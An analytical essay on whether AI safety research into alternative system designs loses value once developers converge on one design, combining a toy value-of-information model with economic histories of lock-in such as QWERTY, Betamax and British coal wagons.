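# Technical lock-in in AI and the value of safety research on alternative designs

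## What is the argument, and what counts as a paradigm in AI?

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims that their developers never intended. Most safety researchers work on the kind of system that companies already build, looking for ways to train it better, monitor it, or understand what goes on inside it. A typical example, from Google DeepMind's research agenda *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is training a model to check with its user before it takes an important and irreversible action. This changes how the model behaves but not what kind of system it is.

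A smaller number of researchers work on alternative designs, which differ from the usual way of building AI and should be safer from the start. Keep The Future Human, a proposal for AI that people can reliably control, describes one. Its "Tool" systems would combine several AI components with conventional software so that people could follow what the parts were doing. Some components might be black boxes, but no single one would come close to general human-level ability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the choice as between making AI safe and making safe AI, and research programmes such as Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI are attempts to make safe AI.

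According to the lock-in argument, research on alternative designs matters only if it comes before the industry settles on one way of building AI. After that, developers will not adopt another, however safe it is. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what counts as "one way of building AI".

### How today's systems are built

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how general-purpose AI works. It relies on deep learning, in which a program passes data through a neural network, made up of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its "weight". When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and after enough adjustments the network has learned patterns that nobody programmed into it. Most leading models use a type of neural network called the transformer. Its distinctive part is an "attention"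 mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most at a given point, such as the words that determine what a sentence means.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't tailored to a particular task. Much of the second stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check can test the answers.

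Customers use products built around a model. A chatbot is a model with a chat window and usually some filters. A tool-using agent is a model plus "scaffolding", software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

This description contains four design choices, each at a different level. The learning method is deep learning, the architecture is the transformer, the training recipe is pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, and the product is a chatbot or a tool-using agent.

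### A paradigm can change at one level and stay put at another

In this report, a paradigm is the shared way an industry builds a technology. People often claim that the paradigm in AI has or hasn't changed without saying which level they mean. An example from each level shows how much the level matters.

The learning method can change completely while the product remains the same kind of program. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by rules that its engineers had supplied. Two decades later, AlphaZero used a neural network trained by playing against itself. Both programs played chess by searching through possible moves.

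The best example of a new paradigm in architecture comes from computer vision. The standard network for recognising images was once the convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Transformers assume less, and according to the DeepMind agenda, they overtook convolutional networks only when researchers trained them on far more than the one million images of the usual dataset. This changed the architecture but not the learning method. Even the architectural change may have been smaller than it looked. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), a paper on the dangers of uniformity in machine learning, cites work in which convolutional networks became competitive again after researchers added some of the engineering introduced with transformers.

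The training recipe has changed more recently. For years, developers improved models mainly by making the pretraining run larger. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. The resulting "reasoning systems" are still transformers, but they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

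Products that take very different forms can use identical weights. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models both as a chatbot and inside Claude Code, an agent that writes software.

Published claims about "the paradigm" differ in this way. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) follows the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn in using the term for the set of theories and methods that guides a community's inquiry, and counts the arrival of large pretrained models such as GPT-3 as a new paradigm. DeepMind defines the "current paradigm" much more broadly, as any approach that scales up computation and data, uses learning and search to turn them into capability, and improves the algorithms that do so. This includes language models, game-playing systems, tool use and agents. It would exclude, for example, systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains. Under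 this definition, the paradigm could continue even if transformers were no longer used.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) suggests that it is better to ask how new a paradigm one has in mind. Alexander arranges the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s near the root, followed by modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. One can then ask how far back a future system would share an ancestor with present ones. Two critics of language models, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, both say that a new paradigm is needed, but they mean changes of different depth. LeCun, on Alexander's reading, expects human-level AI to come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects it to come from a combination of deep learning and something else.

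Scholars of other industries ran into the same confusion. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed decades of studies on how industries settle on a standard design and found that the studies disagreed about the level of analysis. They proposed treating a product as a nested hierarchy in which some parts change quickly while others stay the same. In one case they reviewed, makers of hard disk drives moved from removable disc packs to fixed discs, then kept the fixed disc while repeatedly shrinking its diameter. Murmann and Frenken also suggested that some components resist change because they affect many of the product's functions at once, so replacing one disturbs everything that depends on it.

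They were not writing about AI, but the idea applies to it fairly well. A developer that gave up deep learning would have to redo nearly everything above it, while one that turns a chatbot into an agent can keep the same network. The learning method should therefore be the hardest of the four levels to replace, and the form of the product the easiest. This ordering is rough because the levels overlap (a network can keep some transformer layers and replace others).

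### The argument, premise by premise

Path dependence, a term from economics, means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Railway gauges are the usual example. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that the Union's victory in the Civil War did much to make one of them the standard, though the victory had little to do with which width was best for trains.

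Lock-in is a state in which each developer would lose more than it gained by switching to another design, even if that design would have been better for everyone. The classic account is the economist Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, technologies compete for users, and each one improves as more people adopt it (increasing returns). Small early accidents can then lead the whole economy to adopt one technology, even if it isn't the better one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not reverse this. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses "lock-in" more strictly, only for cases where a past choice makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible. On the definition used here, developers can still switch to the alternatives at a cost, which may fall over time.

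Writers on AI also speak of the lock-in of values or political power, for instance when a government uses AI to make its own rule permanent. Technical lock-in is separate, because the industry could build transformers for a century while values and governments kept changing.

The lock-in argument can now be put in four steps:

1. Developers converge on a design.
2. Convergence makes it costly to switch to another design.
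3. Safety research reduces risk through the designs that developers choose.
4. Therefore research on other designs loses value as convergence proceeds.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) gives an early version of the first two steps. It describes a sequence familiar from the literature on path dependence, in which a powerful but flawed design gains momentum, researchers study a narrower range of ideas, and people regret the result later, when the design's full drawbacks become apparent. The paper is about deep learning and came out two years before ChatGPT.

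One could test premise 1 by measuring what share of leading models uses each design and whether that share is rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most of the best general-purpose models are transformers, which supports the premise for architecture. Each level needs its own count, since developers can agree on the transformer and still experiment freely with training recipes.

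The evidence relevant to premise 2 is how high the switching costs are, and whether developers have switched anyway when something better came along. *Should attention be all we need?* calls the switching cost in machine learning extremely high, largely because of the time that has gone into shared software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and adds that each decision to stick with the familiar approach makes the next such decision easier. The DeepMind agenda points to money and skills. The cost of training a frontier model grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, a workforce has trained for the present methods, and switching could strand expensive assets. But the agenda also acknowledges that if each generation costs several times more than the last, a design that delivered the same capability for less money would become more attractive every year. Large spending also does not by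 itself show a large switching cost, which depends on how much of the investment a new design could not reuse.

Premise 3 may well be the weakest of the three. Research on a design that nobody adopts could still produce a technique that developers add to the design they do use, or give a regulator a counterexample when a company says that nothing safer is possible. A record of alternative designs that disappeared without influencing mainstream products would support the premise, while cases in which a design failed but developers used its ideas in mainstream products would count against it. The research might also change which design developers choose, which is the hope behind most work on alternative designs. The premise therefore counts least against such research before convergence, when the choice is still open.

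Step 4 follows only if the premises hold at the same level of design, and the argument often goes wrong on this point. The best evidence of convergence concerns the transformer, but much of the evidence of switching costs concerns deep learning as a whole, since PyTorch and the chips can also run neural networks that are not transformers. Neither body of evidence establishes that the industry is stuck with the transformer. An alternative design that changed only the training recipe would face few of these switching costs, while one that did not use neural networks would face nearly all of them. The direct test of step 4 would compare what became of alternative designs proposed before the industry converged with what became of those proposed afterwards.

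### The mirror-image worry

Other people have the opposite worry, that research on today's systems will lose its value if the paradigm changes, because nobody will build those systems any more.

The DeepMind agenda's whole approach assumes that the present paradigm will continue, but the agenda considers two ways this assumption could fail. If progress stalled, much of the research would become less relevant, but so would the danger, and the approach would "fail relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm replaced the present one, many of the plans would no longer apply, but the danger would remain.

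Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has a strong form of this worry. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them would agree, if asked, that the algorithms might change, but they answer every other question as if they won't. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, which might need perhaps one gaming graphics card to train and between zero and thirty person-years of work to go from unimpressive to superhuman. If so, there would be almost no time to redo the safety research after the switch. Byrnes says these are guesses, and the post works out what would follow if language models fall short without arguing that they will.

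Both worries are about the timing of research. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord (2014) weighed two considerations that bear on this. Early work suffers from "nearsightedness", because the further off a danger is, the more likely the work is to address the wrong part of it. But "course setting" is more valuable the earlier it happens, since a ship heading the wrong way gets further off course with every day of delay. Ord thought that nearsightedness could plausibly cut the value of specific research to less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that good course setting could be worth ten times as much if done early. Research on alternative designs is course setting according to the lock-in argument, while the mirror-image worry is that research on present systems is nearsighted. An alternative design can be nearsighted too, if its inventor guesses wrong about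 what future AI will need.

The lock-in argument depends on the dominant design staying in place, while the mirror-image worry depends on its being replaced. Both can be right over the same years only if they apply to different levels. Suppose that deep learning lasts another twenty years while developers replace the training recipe every three. A researcher who wants to build AI out of explicit, checkable rules would wait two decades without seeing the field switch. A colleague who had spent years learning to monitor chains of thought could lose the object of study if a new recipe produced models that no longer wrote down their reasoning. Work on access controls and logging would hardly be affected in either case, since those methods require only that the AI be a program running on a computer.

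## How much is research on an alternative design worth after convergence?

The third premise of the lock-in argument is that safety research reduces risk only through the designs that developers choose. If that is right, one can value a project by the choices its result could change. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Ronald Howard set out the theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Its basic rule is that a finding has no decision value if decision-makers would make the same choices without it, even if the finding is true and important.

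### Learning too late

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies irreversible choices. It shows that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefit, which is a reason to restrict it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a tract of land. The owner can develop the land now or wait. Development is permanent, and by the start of the second period the owner learns how valuable each use will be.

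Suppose, for example, that developed land will be worth 60 in the second period, while wild land will be worth either 100 or 0 with equal probability. An owner who had to decide today would develop, because 60 is more than the expected 50. An owner who can wait until the value of wild land is known will keep the land wild if it is worth 100 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 80. The information is therefore worth 20. In general, information is worth the expected value of choosing with it minus the highest expected value available without it, which is never negative.

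The same information is worth nothing to an owner who has already built on the land. It is also worth nothing to an owner who can still choose, if wild land could turn out to be worth at most 55, because that owner would develop anyway. Research on alternative AI designs can be worth nothing for the same two reasons. Developers may no longer be able to switch at a tolerable cost, or they may be able to switch but not want to.

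Economists call the 20 "option value" or "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher stresses that this value exists only if the owner can delay and learns something in the meantime. For AI, keeping the choice of design open therefore achieves little if nobody studies the other designs.

Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result also depends on information arriving with time whether or not development goes ahead, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption fits AI poorly. Researchers can't find out whether an alternative AI design works just by waiting, and they learned much of what they know about the dangers of language models by building and using them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two economic models that reach different conclusions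 for a similar reason. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's risks over time and adopts it gradually. In Joshua Gans's, people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours adopting faster. Option value is therefore a better argument for funding research on alternatives than for holding back the dominant design.

Cabral and Kretschmer's *Standards battles and public policy* adds to Arthur's model of competing technologies a policymaker who must decide how long to wait before acting. The policymaker knows that most users would prefer one of two standards on its merits but doesn't know which, and learns by watching what people adopt. Users also benefit from being on the same standard as others, so once one standard leads by enough, even people who prefer the other will join it. A policymaker who cares only about future users should wait until the leader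 is about to reach that point, and then support the other standard until it has made up half the gap. Waiting that long yields the most information, and waiting longer would add none because everyone would then pick the leader regardless of preference.

This policymaker loses nothing by waiting and knows exactly where the point of no return is. Nobody knows where it is for the transformer or for deep learning, so it would be sensible to act earlier than the model implies.

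A research project on an alternative design is a bit like a company's pilot project. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, compares deploying at once, running a limited pilot, and waiting. A business that waits keeps its option open but learns nothing about using AI in its own operations. It does learn from a pilot, which has value only because it changes what the business can do when it decides later. But the business that pays for the pilot also makes that later decision, while safety researchers who develop an alternative design usually have no say over what OpenAI or Google builds.

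### From a result to a safer system

Several things must go right before such research makes anyone safer. Multiplying them gives a simple formula:

value = s × o × a × G

Here s is the chance that the research works, o is the chance that a window is open, a is the chance that developers then adopt the alternative design, and G is the gain if they do. A window is a period in which developers could still choose a different design. For the landowner who has already built, o is zero, and for the one who would develop in any case, a is zero.

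Whether a developer adopts the design depends on a second formula. It switches if

counted safety benefit + capability gain > switching cost

The capability gain may be negative, since safer systems often carry an alignment tax, meaning they cost more or can do less. The safety benefit includes only what the developer counts, which can be much less than the whole benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs in a race where a catastrophe at any of them destroys what they all stand to gain. In the model, each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds.

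Suppose there are three such labs, and one of them could avert expected losses of 90, spread equally over the three, by moving to a safer design. If it counts only its own losses, the benefit is 30. Suppose also that the new design is slightly less capable, which costs the lab 5, and that switching costs 40. The lab keeps its current design, because the remaining benefit of 25 is less than the cost of switching. It would switch if it counted the full 90. Even that figure leaves out losses to people who don't own a lab, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the potential harms fall on third parties. Customers can give the lab some of the missing incentive. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that use AI bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for safer AI.

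Gan's model also suggests that the main obstacle to switching designs may be lost time. In its baseline, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, yet the labs still refuse to slow down. Impatience and the uncounted hazard together would explain refusing a reduction of only 0.75 points, so the contest for commercial leadership must account for the rest. This finding is weakened by the fact that Gan sets the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the speed the scenario assumes. But if real labs behave at all like those in the model, the months lost rebuilding on a new design could deter them more than the money.

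Designs that need little rebuilding have a much better chance of being adopted after convergence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety technique that adds synthetic documents to the existing training data and needs no new algorithm or architecture. The paper argues that developers are more likely to use techniques that are simple to implement and do little damage to general capabilities.

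The switching cost should be counted only once, so here an open window means that the switching cost is low enough for a good alternative to have a chance of being adopted, and *a* is the probability that this particular design is good enough.

### An example with made-up numbers

None of the numbers in this example is an estimate. Suppose that the research has a 20% chance of working (s = 0.2), that developers would adopt the design with a 30% chance if a window were open (a = 0.3), and that adoption would be worth 100 units (G = 100). Then

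value = 0.2 × o × 0.3 × 100 = 6 × o

The window is open now, so a result that arrived today would be worth 6. Suppose the window closes at a rate of 0.25 a year, so that it stays open for four years on average, and never reopens. The chance that it is still open after t years is then e^(−0.25t), which is 37% after 4 years and 8% after 10, so results that arrive at those times are worth 2.2 and 0.5. This is the lock-in argument in its pure form, and under it slow research programmes are worth much less than fast ones.

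Now suppose that a closed window reopens at a rate of 0.15 a year, or after about seven years on average. The chance that it is open after t years becomes

o = 0.375 + 0.625 × e^(−0.4t)

The 0.375 is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.25), the long-run share of time that the window is open, and the 0.4 is the sum of the two rates. Results are now worth 3.0 after 4 years and 2.3 after 10, and their value levels off at about 2.25 instead of falling to zero. After 10 years, the same research is worth almost five times as much as it would be if the window never reopened.

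### A finished result can wait

Developers can return to a published design when they have a reason to, so the example has so far been too pessimistic in assuming that they consider a result only on the day it arrives. But at some point they may build decisive systems, meaning AI so powerful that the design it happens to use determines how things turn out, and any safer design after that comes too late.

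Suppose that decisive systems arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, or in five years on average. For a finished result whose window is closed, what matters is whether the window reopens before they arrive. The chance of that is

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.2) = 0.43

The result is therefore worth 6 × 0.43, or 2.6, and not zero.

Safety results can also lose value as AI becomes more capable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this loss over an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts, and developers pause for a year at the start to do safety research. The pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all earlier knowledge stays useful, and by 44 points if only half is still useful at the end of the period. These figures are based on one forecasting group's judgments, not measurements. If we add the same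 effect to our example and assume a shelved result loses value at 10% a year, its value drops from 2.6 to 2.0. In Gan's model, the loss depends on how much capability has advanced rather than on elapsed time, so research on a shelved design would lose value fastest when the dominant design was improving fastest.

If researchers wait for a window to open before they start, it may close again before they finish. With the closing rate used here, a five-year project that started on the day the window opened would have a 29% chance of finishing in time. The project would therefore be worth 1.7 on that day (ignoring later windows), while a result that was already finished would be worth the full 6. Toby Ord makes a related point about "serial depth". Some research has to happen in stages, each building on the one before, so adding more people at the end doesn't make up for a late start. Ord is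 less sure of this than of the other considerations in his essay and doesn't know how many years ahead the work has to begin. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an essay from the research group Forethought, likewise warns that something would be lost if people put off all the work that pays off in the long run.

The best argument for waiting is that research may become easier, particularly with help from AI. Gan tests this by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the 18 months. The best time to pause is still the beginning, unless half of the early knowledge also fades. In that case the best time is month nine, but pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at the beginning.

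Unfinished research may also have some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can direct future AI researchers towards a half-developed research agenda, and that without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. In the formula, this raises s for projects that humans could not complete in time. One commenter on the post objects that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, given what else the researchers could be doing. Another says that AI agents will pursue a neglected agenda only if the leaders of AI companies respect it or the agents see its value themselves. A third replies that outsiders can use publicly available models to work on whatever they like. This depends on whether companies keep selling access to their best models, which other commenters doubt.

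### Which inputs drive the answer

The value is proportional to s, a and G. All three are hard to estimate, and a tenfold error in one would outweigh everything else in the example. They determine how much the research is worth at any time, but the share of that value it loses after convergence depends mainly on how often windows reopen and how soon decisive systems arrive. The table gives the value of a finished result whose window is closed, for different averages of these two, with no loss from staleness.

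| Average time until the window reopens | Decisive systems in 20 years on average | In 5 years | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 7 years | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 5.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The rows could represent different levels of design. If developers often change their training recipe but almost never their learning method, a safer recipe belongs near the bottom of the table and a replacement for deep learning near the top. The record of past changes in AI provides partial evidence of how often windows have reopened.

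The deadline also affects research that is still under way, because decisive systems may arrive before the result does. In the example, the chance that they have not arrived is 45% after 4 years and 14% after 10. Allowing for this, and assuming results can be kept until they are needed, a result due in 4 years is worth 1.9 today and one due in 10 years is worth 0.5. If windows never closed, the figures would be 2.7 and 0.8. Convergence therefore removes about a third of the value, while the deadline removes more than half in the first case and 86% in the second. The deadline would reduce the value of a ten-year project to make transformers safer by just as much. Some of what people attribute to lock-in may be a general problem with slow research when time is short.

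The example also assumes that a is the same for every window, which is doubtful. If developers are reconsidering their architecture because somebody has found a more capable one, they will probably adopt that one, and any safer design already developed will have to compete with it. They may be far more interested in the safer design if an accident or a new law prompted the rethink. Safer designs could therefore have very different chances of adoption in two industries where windows are equally frequent.

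### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a success only when developers adopt the whole design, but they might instead borrow part of it for the systems they already build. Suppose that a successful project has a 30% chance of producing such a part, and that the part is worth 10 units, a tenth of the gain from the whole design. This adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 units. Ten years into a permanent lock-in, the total would rise from 0.5 to 1.1. How often safety results carry over from one design to another therefore matters most when the lock-in argument looks strongest.

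Negative results can also be valuable if they change a decision. Suppose a funder is about to spend 1.5 units on a full research programme with a 20% chance of working, and a small pilot could reveal beforehand whether it will work. The pilot would save the 1.5 units four times out of five, so it is worth 1.2 units on average before counting its own cost. It would save nothing if the funder did not plan to fund the full programme.

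The formula also assumes that the research doesn't change o or a. But a convincing demonstration might make developers reconsider, or show them an easier way to switch. If it raised the reopening rate from 0.15 to 0.2 a year, the waiting result would have a 50% chance of being in time, and its value would rise from 2.6 to 3.0. The higher rate would also help every other safer design waiting to be used at that level. A project could therefore be worthwhile even if its own design is never used, although researchers are likely to overestimate how persuasive their demonstrations are.

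The formula overstates the research's value because of at least one omission. Ord notes that mainstream researchers might have done the early work anyway. Strictly, s should be the chance that the project produces something that would not otherwise have existed in time.

### Worth less than before, or worth less than something else?

According to step 4 of the lock-in argument, research on other designs loses value as convergence proceeds. Deciding whether to work on something else also requires comparing this research with the next-best project, though people tend to hear the loss of value alone as advice to switch.

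Suppose that a team could instead work on monitoring the reasoning of today's models, with a 50% chance of success, an 80% chance of adoption and a gain of 5. That project is worth 2.0 if it delivers straight away. Research on the alternative design is worth 6 while the window is wide open. If windows never reopen, it is worth 2.2 when the result arrives after 4 years, still slightly more than monitoring, but only 0.5 after 10 years, when monitoring is clearly better. Cost can also change which project is better. If research on the alternative design costs four times as much as monitoring, it yields only 1.5 per unit of cost even with the window wide open, so monitoring was the better choice even before convergence.

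The monitoring project can lose value in the same way. If it takes four years, and developers replace their training recipe every three years on average, there is a 26% chance that the recipe it was made for will still be in use when it finishes. This lowers the project's value from 2.0 to 0.5, unless the method also works on the new recipe.

The value of each kind of work also depends on how many people are already doing it, because the first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the next few hundred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects less incentive to invest in research on alternatives as long as the current paradigm keeps delivering progress. Safety researchers who stay with alternative designs may then find easier problems still unsolved, but they will have fewer colleagues and less money to solve them. A similar argument supports work on present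 systems. Ord, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, observes that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra piece of work done beforehand counts for more. If decisive systems do arrive in the next few years, developers will most likely build them much as they build AI today.

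## What locks a technology in, and do the same forces act on AI?

The second premise of the lock-in argument is that once developers converge on one design, switching to another is costly. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how this happens and how often it leaves people with the wrong technology. Most of their evidence comes from typewriters, video recorders and railways, so it applies to AI only if AI developers face similar costs and choices.

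### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, developed the model he later published in his 1989 paper. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and cannot wait or switch later. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

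Suppose getting the technology one prefers is worth 5, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. If 14 people have chosen A and 10 have chosen B, a newcomer who prefers B gets 10 + 5 = 15 from B and 14 from A, so they choose B. If 16 people have chosen A instead, the same newcomer gets 15 from B and 16 from A, so they choose A. Once the lead is above 5, every newcomer picks the leader whatever their preference, and each choice makes the lead bigger.

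Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. One technology will eventually reach a lead of 6, after 36 adopters on average, but nobody can tell beforehand which one.

Being better makes a technology more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. If A's supporters value their preference at 10 while B's supporters still value theirs at 5, B needs a lead of 11 to win everybody over and A needs a lead of only 6. A then wins with probability 11/17, or about 65%. B wins the remaining 35% of the time, even though people would be better off on average with A.

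Timing matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, because the subsidy needed to bring B's supporters back to B grows with A's lead. In the same example, that subsidy is just over 1 when the lead is 6 and more than 45 when the lead is 50.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces another example from the 1989 paper, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever adopts B. After 90 adoptions, a newcomer gets 19 from A, but would get 31 from B if all 90 had chosen B.

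These results depend on strong assumptions: nobody can wait for a technology to improve, nobody owns either technology, and the benefits of adoption keep growing. Arthur notes that the two technologies can share the market if the improvements eventually run out. This could well matter for AI, because if each year of engineering improves the transformer less than the last, a rival design could catch up without receiving as much work as the transformer has had.

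### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would clash less often. Two Kyoto University researchers disputed this explanation in 2011, concluding that the layout developed to suit telegraph operators, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction The Legend of the QWERTY Keyboard*. Remington took over the machine in 1873, but by 1880 there were only about 5,000 in the United States. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to clash, and a few of these came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

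David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which people first learned on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. David identified three conditions that together produce lock-in. The parts of a system must fit each other, as a typist's skill must fit the keyboard; the system must become cheaper to use as it spreads; and some of the investment must be hard to undo. By the 1890s, manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

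AI users have learned very little that is specific to the transformer. Most type ordinary language and know nothing about the underlying network. A company could replace the transformer behind its chatbot without retraining its customers, much as a typewriter maker could redesign the mechanism and keep the keyboard. Users' habits therefore lock in the form of the product but hardly affect the choice of architecture.

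Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, rejected David's account, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the keyboard August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and described it again in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in *Reason* magazine.

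The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, who practised on QWERTY, improved by only 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

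A more careful test in the 1950s went against Dvorak. Earle Strong, working for the US government's General Services Administration, retrained ten typists on Dvorak. They needed more than 25 days at four hours a day to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than ten similar typists practising on QWERTY.

Strong's test is good evidence that retraining was not worth the cost, but other evidence suggests that Dvorak has a small advantage for someone learning to type from scratch. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% better. Puffert cites an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Puffert also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which relied on typing lessons, not the Navy.

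Galbraith and Kay (2025) observe in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that QWERTY is still the classic example of an inferior standard that won by accident. It is probably a case of lock-in to a slightly worse design, so it only weakly supports the idea that an industry will stay with a design much worse than an available alternative.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

Five years after their critique of the keyboard example, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people could have known about a better option and feasibly reached it, but didn't. They argued that only the third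 degree is a real market failure, and that it is rare.

They thought it rare because someone can usually profit by preventing it. In Arthur's example of identical adopters, a company that owned technology B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price once enough people had adopted it. For this strategy to fail, somebody would have to know that B was better and pass up the profit.

Their main case is the contest between the Betamax and VHS video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS used a larger cassette that could hold more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, they recorded for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Betamax lost despite its head start because it suited buyers less. Puffert replies that increasing returns were also at work,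 because suppliers and shops backed VHS partly in the belief that it would win, though even on that account the first design on the market lost.

The best counterexample is the less famous case of British coal wagons. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations made the railways either carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. So the wagons stayed until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War. Whether this counts as third-degree path dependence depends on how much it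 would have cost to change the rules earlier, which Scott did not calculate.

Whether anyone made a mistake matters less for AI safety than it did to the economists. Suppose developers had excellent reasons to choose the transformer, and a safer architecture arrives after switching has become too expensive. This would be second-degree path dependence, and on Liebowitz and Margolis's view the market would not have failed, but the safer architecture would still go unused. Arthur thought the most common real cases were much like this. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, everything around the technology has adapted to it.

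Profit is also a weaker incentive to fix a dangerous technology than to fix a poor video recorder. Customers will pay for a longer recording time because they get the benefit. The owner of a safer AI design can charge a developer only for the part of the safety benefit that the developer counts, which was 30 out of 90 in the earlier example of three labs. In this respect, AI is more like the coal wagons, where much of the gain went to people who had no say in the decision.

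One of Liebowitz and Margolis's own examples suggests that safer designs would be easier to adopt if they reused existing equipment. They point out in Reason that users of Microsoft's DOS operating system did leave it, but mostly for Windows rather than Apple's Macintosh. Switching to Windows let them keep a lot of hardware that they would have had to throw out for a Macintosh.

### A laboratory test of lock-in

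History doesn't show what would have happened if the other technology had gone first, so Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used volunteers to test the theory that people get stuck on a worse technology in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). According to their summary, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty rounds of competition, even when it had a large head start. The blog concluded that the theory "probably should be laid to rest".

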